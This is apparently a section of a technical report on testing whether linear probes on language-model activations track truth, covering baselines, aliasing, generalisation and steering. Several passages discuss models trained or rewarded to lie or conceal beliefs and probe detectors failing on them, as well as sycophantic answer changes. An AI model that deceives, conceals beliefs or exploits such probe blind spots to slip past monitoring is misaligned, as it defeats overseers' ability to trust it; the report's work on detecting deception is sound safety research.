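For a contrastive, orthogonal probe, the validation split used to choose the layer should also be used to choose the penalty strength and the number of probes, because each extra option tried makes it more likely that the best score is due to chance. The split should contain both plain and negated statements, preferably on several topics. If several layers score within sampling error of the best, a layer from the middle of that plateau is a safer choice than the top-scoring one. Publishing the test curve for all layers, with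 the chosen layer marked, lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

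## Checking that the probe tracks truth

A probe can reach a high AUROC at a well-chosen layer by tracking answer length, popular belief or the instructions in the prompt instead of truth. Simple baselines show how much of that score is possible without any information about truth. Harder tests use data in which one of these other features predicts a different label from the correct one.

### Baselines

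The simplest baseline is a probe with random weights. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger's random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so a trained probe that scores 80% on those datasets is little better than an untrained one. Without the rule that reverses every probe below 50%, the random directions would have averaged 50%. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, and doubted that random directions do so well on most models and datasets.

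A fair baseline for a labelled probe is the average score of about 100 random directions on the test statements, with each direction's sign chosen on the training statements. If the trained probe barely beats this baseline, almost any direction separates the classes nearly as well, so the probe's weights do not identify a special direction.

Another baseline is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled training labels, leaving the activations and test labels unchanged, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). With contrast pairs, it makes sense to swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that each pair keeps one true and one false example. Over many shuffles, the AUROC should average 0.5. A higher average means that the test labels have influenced a choice, such as the layer or the sign. This control can't detect test examples that nearly copy training examples,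 because the training labels of the originals are now random too. It also can't detect whether the original probe relies on length, because shuffling breaks the link between length and label.

A classifier that sees only the text covers that gap. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, treats its accuracy as a floor and asks how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

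Garg trained classifiers on short strings of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements. The classifiers scored near chance on most of the datasets, including 0.46 on the city sentences. But they scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets that compare numbers, with sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Training and testing a probe on one of those two datasets can therefore give almost no evidence that it tracks anything beyond the wording.

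Training on one dataset and testing on another is more informative, because clues in the wording rarely carry over. The table compares the accuracy of the text classifier with that of Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes on two Llama-2 models.

| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
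| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the probes close 94% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. In the bottom row, the words that mark a true "larger than" sentence mark a false "smaller than" one, and both the 13B probe and the text classifier get nearly every answer wrong. Training on both versions of a statement seems to prevent this failure. Even the good results show only that the probes don't rely on simple wording, because a probe that tracked plausibility instead of truth would also beat this floor.

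A stronger text classifier is a harder baseline for the probe to beat. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correct answers much better than simple features such as the average log probability of the tokens, but they did not beat a language model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the same text. Such a tie is hard to interpret. The probe may still be tracking truth, because the fine-tuned model has also learned many facts, but the researcher could have predicted correctness equally well without using the hidden states.

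When the model writes its own answers, a probe can also use the difficulty of the question to predict whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for correctness with baselines built from the prompt, including the category of the question. The probes were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline over all questions. Within single categories, the difference ranged from −2.5 to +3.0 points, which is within the noise. Contrast pairs avoid this problem because both answers share a question. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* also balances the labels so that the answer alone doesn't predict them. For example, "Paris" might be the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another.

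The last baseline is the model's own stated answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, computed a mean difference from 50 labelled questions and used it to pick answers for 12 models. On three general-knowledge benchmarks, this method scored 3.4 to 26.0 points lower than letting the model choose a letter, across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, it scored higher for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points.

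The probe's advantage on TruthfulQA resembles the 40-point gap that Li and colleagues found, but it seems to be the exception. A direction computed from the answers without their questions kept 96% of the accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to truth in the answer text, because the direction also worked on plain true and false statements. Some of the accuracy may come from style, since surface features alone separate TruthfulQA's answers moderately well. A probe that is less accurate than the model's own answers may still track truth, but it is useful as a detector only if it catches errors the model makes.

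### Setting truth against a rival explanation

Baselines can't show which of several coinciding properties the probe follows. To find out, the researcher needs true and false statements at each level of the rival property. With popular belief as the rival, that makes four groups. Suppose their average scores are:

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 1 |
| False | −1 | −3 |

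Truth raises the score by 4 points and popularity raises it by 2, so the probe responds to both. If the scores vary little within each group, the overall AUROC is still close to 1. A researcher who looked only at that number would miss the effect of popularity, which might matter more on harder questions.

The same design works for likelihood, using negated statements, and for the user's opinion, using prompts in which the user backs either the right or the wrong answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe separating falsehoods people believed in a historical period from other falsehoods was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. Nearly orthogonal weights are weak evidence that the two probes are independent. Comparing the truth probe's scores on the two kinds of falsehood is a more direct test.

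### Perfect aliasing

Sometimes the training data make it impossible to separate truth from a competing feature, even with correct labels and unlimited examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly if the user is an ally and flip if the user is a rival. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

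Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where honesty is expected:

1. With allies, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer therefore have identical labels, and training gives them identical weights.
2. New conversations with allies can't tell the two apart, because the labels agree there as well. If the model always gives the prescribed answer, its actual answer agrees with them too.
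3. With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites. A probe that follows the prescribed answer now ranks the conversations backwards as a truth probe.
4. Swapping all the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. The probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer therefore add up to exactly 1 with rivals.

Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. As a toy example, let t be +1 or −1 for the true bit and a be +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer, and suppose the activation is (t, 2a). With allies, a = t, so the activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the mean difference points along (1, 2) and separates them perfectly. With rivals, a = −t, so a true bit of 1 gives (1, −2), which scores 1 − 4 = −3 along that direction, and a true bit of 0 scores +3. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although the first coordinate still equals t.

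Something similar happened in a real model. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals over three training runs. Probes trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probes' failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

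To fix this, the training data must include cases where the true answer and the prescribed answer differ. In the toy example, the second coordinate then averages zero for both labels, and the mean difference becomes (1, 0). Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 in every conversation, so that a probe could not succeed by predicting the next token. Bürger and colleagues solved the same kind of problem by adding negated statements to the training data.

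The comparison is limited because the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled lies, which a researcher may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the bit, so a probe could be detecting a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe was then at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes copying a less likely explanation. However, that model lied to rivals only part of the time.

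Retraining a probe for every new prompt can also falsely suggest that a model has stopped representing truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on allies for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a fixed probe, trained once on a different version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on allies, but the retrained one scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one 0.986, so the apparent loss of truth came from the retrained probe's new weights. A fixed probe can fail too, for example when the task changes, so both scores are worth reporting.

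### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far a truth probe carries over to other subjects. They used five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the number of human chromosomes
- logical, such as a = c following from a = b and b = c
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
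- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to do something

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes were logistic regressions trained on its layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probes also worked on some existing tests of deception, such as one about insider trading.

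The probes failed on two new datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues first asked science and maths questions to find the model's usual answer, and asked again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular option. The model agrees with the expert in both halves of each pair but abandons its usual answer in only one, so the label can't be inferred from agreement alone. The results were similar when they kept only questions the model had originally got right. The sycophantic answers to these questions were false as well as dishonest, so the difference between dishonesty and falsehood can't alone explain the failure.

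The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so the dataset labels true statements as lies. A perfect probe for literal truth would therefore score 0 and a perfect probe for meeting the user's expectations would score 1, but the observed score was 0.55, which fits neither. A researcher who only wants to detect literal truth should reverse these labels before scoring the probe.

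A single probe trained on all the datasets had a high AUROC on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even where probes trained on one kind of truth fail to find them. But this probe has to score a false statement as honest after the dishonest-person prompt and as dishonest elsewhere, so it detects honesty as they define it rather than literal truth. Its training data also included examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible without assuming that the data cover everything.

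The failure on sycophancy may partly come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. A probe validated on a base model therefore needs retesting on the chat model built from it.

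After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that several kinds of truth shared, they could still train probes that were accurate on one kind and close to chance on the others. An extra orthogonal probe at a layer could likewise be accurate on only one kind, so each probe in a group needs its own transfer test.

### Longer conversations and hidden beliefs

A probe can also fail because the false claim is in an unfamiliar position in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations with an assistant. Probes trained on the plain statements worked well when the conversation ended with the claim, but poorly when small talk followed it. Probes trained on short conversations also did poorly when small talk followed the claim.

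Ending each conversation with a fixed request to think about truth and lies in it considerably improved transfer to the longer versions, but slightly lowered accuracy on some short ones. Asking the model to count letters instead also helped, but less, so some of the benefit came from ending every conversation the same way. Another option is to read the activation at the end of the assistant's claim, which later small talk cannot change.

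Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, so they tested the direction but not the threshold. A detector that classifies one conversation at a time would also need a threshold that works across formats.

Success on prompted lies is weak evidence that a probe will find a belief the model was trained to conceal. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models trained to conceal a belief and verified the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that uses the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney notes that the comparison favours this detector because the verification selected beliefs that appear in the reasoning.

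### Prominent features that have nothing to do with truth

Methods without truth labels are especially likely to find the wrong feature. Burns and colleagues suggested that truth is a salient feature, partly because CCS often worked with few examples. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. Let f be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a loss of

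$$\big[f - (1-(1-f))\big]^2 + \min(f,\,1-f)^2 = 0,$$

which is the lowest possible. The proof allows any probe, so it doesn't show that a linear one would find the property in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, while many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They point out that such a probe might only detect whether two words in the prompt match, so it needn't represent Alice's beliefs.

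The best defense of this report's method is that it uses labels. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, because labels unrelated to "Banana" don't train a probe to detect it. Burns also argued that a model may have only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict text. Labels don't rule out a probe that tracks people's beliefs when those beliefs agree with the labels.

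Canavan and colleagues tested whether labels from an easy task help on a harder one. They used a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" sentences, along with unsupervised methods. On school maths problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods tracked political stance more closely than factual correctness, even when the question was about correctness.

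The probe trained with labels had these problems too. Its training set may be part of the reason, because Garg's text classifier reached 0.99 on the same "larger than" sentences. Canavan and colleagues' dataset mixes maths solutions with political opinions. A good truth score would be near the middle for the opinions, but the methods generally scored them about as confidently as the maths. Including opinions in the test set shows whether a probe has a usable middle range.

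### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raise a more general objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and the supervised probe SAPLMA on LLaMA-30B, and both failed to generalise in basic ways, such as from plain to negated statements, as they explain in their post *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. They also argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them. A probe can succeed by following something that correlates with truth in the data, and logical consistency can't identify truth by itself because other properties are consistent too.

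Training on more varied data can rule out some of the other properties a probe might track instead of truth. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements can handle negation, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that changing how formally a medical question is written leaves the truth direction largely intact. The same study confirms that negation and a change of data source still cause failures. Even with more varied data, there may always be some other property that agrees with truth on every example.

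The best check is whether the probe's scores behave like judgements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this with related sentences. Take the claim that New York's days are shortest in December. Its score should rise after a sentence affirming that December is winter there, but not after one denying it. A premise about something else, or one with scrambled letters, should have no effect. There is no obvious reason for a feature that merely correlates with truth to follow this pattern.

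The probes in that study responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant and scrambled ones often moved the scores too, so the reply only partly succeeds. Levinstein and Herrmann object that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that it has found a representation of truth. They don't claim that language models cannot represent truth, and they argue that tracking truth would often help a system achieve other goals.

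### The checks in order

| Check | Passing result | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The trained probe clearly beats their average | Almost any direction separates these classes |
| Shuffled training labels | AUROC averages 0.5 | Test labels influenced a choice, such as the layer |
| Text-only classifier | The probe scores clearly higher, including on other datasets | Wording may explain the score |
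| The model's own answer | The probe catches some of the model's errors | The probe adds nothing to asking the model |
| Truth against a rival | True statements score higher at every level of the rival | The probe follows the rival, at least partly |
| Honest and deceptive prompts | One fixed probe ranks both correctly | The probe may follow the prescribed answer; the model may still hold the truth |
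| Kinds of truth and lies left out of training | AUROC stays high | The direction is specific to the training data |
| False claim earlier in the text | AUROC stays high | The probe depends on where the claim appears |
| Relevant and irrelevant premises | Only relevant premises change the score | The scores are not coherent judgements of truth |

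## Testing the direction by steering the model

A probe can recover the label from a weighted sum of coordinates that the model's later layers never compute. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers use only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 1, but adding any multiple of (1, 0) to the activation doesn't change the model's output.

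Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, they measured the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. At layer 10, the best direction they tried had an AUROC of 0.946, and adding the mean difference raised the margin by 0.455, which multiplies the probability of the true answer relative to the false one by about 1.58. At layer 28, the AUROC was almost as high, at 0.937, but adding the mean difference raised the margin by only 0.011, a factor of 1.01. Steering may have less effect at layer 28 because the model has already used the information by then.

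### How the test works

Steering changes the activations directly and measures what happens to the answers:

1. Record the model's answers to held-out questions without steering.
2. Run the model again, replacing h with h + av from the end of the prompt onwards. Here v is a direction of length 1 and a sets the strength.
3. Measure the change in the answers, such as the share that are truthful or the answer margin.
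4. Apply the same push while the model processes unrelated text, and measure how much its next-word predictions change. This is the side effect.
5. Repeat the test with random directions, at strengths that give the same side effect.
6. Repeat it with −v, which should make the answers less truthful.

The usual measure of the side effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀ and p_T are the probabilities of the next token without and with steering, it is

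$$K = \sum_{t} p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_T(t)},$$

averaged over many pieces of text. If a model gives two words a probability of 50% each and steering changes this to 60% and 40%, K is 0.02. A change to 83% and 17% gives about 0.28.

The side effect must be matched because a stronger push changes everything more, including the answers. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, so Sadeghi and Becker interpolate the effect on the margin linearly in the square root of K. Suppose one strength gives K = 0.0004 and raises the margin by 0.1, and twice that strength gives K = 0.0016 and raises it by 0.3. At K = 0.0009, the square root is 0.03, halfway between 0.02 and 0.04, the square roots for the two measured strengths, so the estimated increase in the margin is 0.2.

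One random direction is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe directions had much larger effects, but a weaker effect could have been indistinguishable from a change of that size. With 19 random directions, a truth direction that is no better than random has only a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. Mean differences computed from shuffled labels are a stricter control, because they tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot.

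### Early results on LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues ran the first version of this test, using truth probes in attention heads. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added ασv to each head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v. The added vector is always the same, so one can build it into the model's bias terms and steer with no extra computation.

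Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison in Truth Forest and measured the side effect of each direction.

| Direction added | True × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Side effect (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 30.6 | – |
| Random | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.1 | 35.4 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.1 | 45.4 | 0.28 |

The mean difference raised the score by 12.5 points and the probe weights raised it by 4.5, but the mean difference also had much larger side effects, as measured by KL divergence. Dividing each gain by the square root of its KL divergence roughly corrects for this. The advantage of the mean difference over the probe weights then shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to about 1.3, and both remain roughly three to four times as effective as the random direction. The correction assumes that the score rises steadily with steering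 strength, which is true only up to a point, because a model steered too strongly starts replying "I have no comment".

Li and colleagues tuned α separately for each direction and got scores of 31.2 for a random direction, 34.8 for the probe weights and 42.3 for the mean difference. They concluded that the mean difference also tolerates stronger steering. Equal values of α don't make a fair comparison, though, because the side effects were 0.02 for their random direction and 0.27 for their mean difference, with α = 20 for both.

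Steering also helped somewhat beyond TruthfulQA. Using the same directions and strength, Li and colleagues raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. They did not test a random direction on these benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of these smaller gains depends on the choice of direction.

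### Probe weights against the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) fixed the main weakness of these comparisons by holding the side effect constant. They also tested directions between a covariance-adjusted discriminant and the mean difference. Raising λ, the constant added to the within-class covariance, moves the direction from the former toward the latter. They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one main layer in each model.

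For truthfulness, they computed the directions from the answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and steered the models on the other 409. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured whether the model predicted a positive or a negative word after "Overall, the experience was". They used 200 Wikipedia sentences to measure the side effect. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the same small value of K, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. A K of 0.002 is like changing a 50–50 prediction to about 53–47.

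The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, and had λ close to the average within-class variance. The strongest steering directions had λ between 10 and 316 times that value and were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered the model only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference did.

A simple calculation explains most of this. Suppose that the answers respond only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. A direction v, added with strength a_v, then has a relative effect of

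$$\frac{\text{effect of } v}{\text{effect of } \delta} \approx \frac{a_v}{a_\delta}\cos(v,\delta),$$

where a_v and a_δ are the strengths that give equal side effects. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the fixed side effect allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as strong, the effect would be 38% of the mean difference's. Across the whole series of directions, these predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects.

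The clearest case of a direction that steers a model but is not a good probe comes from Gemma. Its mean difference vector for truthfulness had an AUROC of just 0.60, but steering with it raised the answer margin by 0.56, almost as much as steering with Qwen's did. Sadeghi and Becker explain that much of the vector's length lies along directions that neither separate the classes nor affect the answers.

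They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts, 60 combinations in all. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the mean difference didn't steer at all.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, the steering prompt included an extra instruction. For sentiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt used only 24. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran the test again with matching texts. The table shows the steering effect of the direction whose λ equals the average within-class variance, relative to the effect of the mean difference. For sentiment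 with matching texts, the best probes had a larger λ, which in Llama was 32 times that variance.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The mean difference was clearly better than this direction in five of the six cases with matching texts. In Gemma, removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect on truthfulness from 0.56 to 0.19, which made this direction look stronger by comparison. In all six cases, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

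Directions between the two extremes sometimes steer better than either. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on separate data steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matching texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction steered clearly better than the mean difference at the main layer, though some did at other layers.

Sadeghi and Becker list several limits. They tested three models and used one truthfulness dataset both to compute and to evaluate the directions. A higher answer margin doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. Equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences don't guarantee equal disruption on the questions. Their directions come from a formula, so the results may not apply exactly to trained probes.

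They tested a random direction only for a third concept, "unknown". Steering toward it should make a model say that it doesn't know. On questions where the model had been wrong and its answers varied between samples, adding the mean difference raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The truthfulness results have no such baseline, so they rank the directions but don't show how much better each one works than a random direction.

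For a contrastive probe, the penalty that gives the best AUROC is probably too weak for steering. The mean difference is a better first choice and takes almost no extra computation. A researcher who wants to steer with the probe itself should retune the penalty using the steering effect on validation questions.

### When probe weights do steer

Probe weights can sometimes steer a model effectively. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system prompt and the user give Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain text. They trained probes on the residual stream to predict which instruction the model would follow. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies. Steering at layer 12 with the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the two outcomes best, raised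 this only to 15.6%. Steering with the average of four logistic regression probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

At a steering strength where the average of the four probes reached 39.5%, the individual probes reached only 11% to 26%. Averaging may have cancelled the parts of the weights that only corrected for noise in one kind of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, which might have done as well or better.

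Their results also show why the generated text needs checking. One setting appeared to double compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. A truthfulness score can mislead in the same way if the scoring model counts broken text as truthful.

Neither kind of direction is guaranteed to work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers, including the probe weights and the mean difference, and none consistently changed success on held-out questions. Its preliminary checks are worth copying because they make a coding error an unlikely explanation for the failure. Steering with zero strength reproduced the original output exactly, and the effect on later activations grew with the strength. However, the evaluations were small and could have missed a modest improvement.

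### SPACE's editing step and results

SPACE also steers the model, but it uses probes only to choose which attention heads to steer. Wang and colleagues rank the heads twice, by how well the probes detect factual errors and by how well they detect departures from the request or context, and keep the heads near the top of both rankings.

To get the directions, they cluster the activations from the two tasks and call those in the overlap of the clusters positive and the rest negative. The target direction for a head is then the average positive activation minus the average negative one:

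$$d = \text{mean}(\text{positive}) - \text{mean}(\text{negative}).$$

A contrastive training step then refines the result. As printed, the definition of a positive example doesn't depend on whether the answer was true. Unless the clustering uses only true answers, d could partly reflect which activations the two tasks share.

During generation, SPACE adds these directions near the end of each layer:

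$$h_\ell = \text{Norm}\Big(h' + \text{MLP}(h') + \alpha \sum_{k} s_k\, d_k\Big),$$

where h′ is the residual stream after attention, k runs over the selected heads and s_k is the standard deviation of a head's activations along its direction d_k. Wang and colleagues collect the activations at h′ but add the directions after the MLP, so the MLP in that layer doesn't respond to the change.

The table shows the results on TruthfulQA for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. TruthX is another method that edits a model's activations to make it more truthful.

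| Method | True × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6 | 66.9 | 86.1 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 59.9 | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 70.8 | 89.7 |
| SPACE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 94.2 |

SPACE raised the combined score by 9.5 points, but more than half of this gain came from a larger share of informative answers. If that share had stayed at 86.1%, the score would have been 61.3, a gain of 3.7 points. SPACE's answers were also barely more truthful than those of TruthX. Wang and colleagues combined published results with their own experiments, so small differences between methods may come from different set-ups.

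The combined score rose more on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 54.8 to 75.8, and less on MiniCPM-1B, from 35.4 to 38.4. On a test of how sentences relate to one another, SPACE also raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's score from 17.4 to 26.1, while TruthX lowered it to 5.8. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that SPACE can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The edit never uses the probe weights, so these results don't validate them as truth directions. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random vectors and got worse results, but this tests the cluster directions. They also don't report whether the side effects were equal. A test of the probes would keep the selected heads fixed and compare the probe weights, the mean difference, the cluster direction and random directions at the same KL divergence. Steering randomly chosen heads as well would show whether the probes select useful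 heads.

### Steering at one layer or several

The effect of steering can disappear before it reaches the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (*Stories in Space*, 2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how the model would rate a story for qualities such as happiness. When they added the probe weights at a single layer about a quarter of the way through the network, probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon faded and the ratings stayed the same. The effect lasted to the output when they added the weights across a span of seven layers, or when they steered with the mean difference at a single layer.

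Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the change, but the added vector may still have been there, undetected by the later probes because their weights pointed in other directions. The model's later layers might be unaffected by it for the same reason. One can test this by subtracting the unsteered activation from the steered one at each later layer and projecting the difference onto the direction that was added. A projection near zero would mean that later layers had cancelled the vector, while a large one would mean that it was still present but did not affect the ratings.

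If a truth probe fails to steer the model at one layer, it is worth testing at several layers at once, with a separate direction computed for each. The random directions used for comparison need to be added at the same layers, because steering at seven layers disturbs the model more than steering at one. Seven layers may not work for truth, which may behave differently from emotions in stories.

### Attention heads or the residual stream

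Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of where to steer in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small models TruthfulQA questions, then challenged their answers with phrases such as "are you sure?". They trained logistic regression probes to detect when a model gives up a correct answer, and steered against the probe weights in different parts of the network. The table shows how often a correct first answer became incorrect, so lower is better.

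| Steering | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe weights, heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe weights, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe weights, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The residual-stream probe was up to 99.6% accurate in Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect. In Llama, steering with it seemed to help, reducing the rate from 51.7% to 44.2%, but random directions in the heads and MLP did about as well. Without those controls, the reduction would have looked like evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Only steering the heads worked clearly better than random directions in both models.

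Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention heads are easier to steer because they carry information from the user's challenge to the model's next answer. They also steered Gemma with Li and colleagues' truth direction. This made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce how often it abandoned a correct answer, so steering towards truth may leave sycophancy unchanged.

These results don't rule out steering truth in the residual stream, since Sadeghi and Becker did so in three models. Genadi and colleagues steered only with probe weights, which may work worse in the residual stream than in a head because the residual stream has far more coordinates along which the weights can differ from the mean difference. Repeating their experiment with the mean difference added to the residual stream would show whether the location or the direction was the problem.
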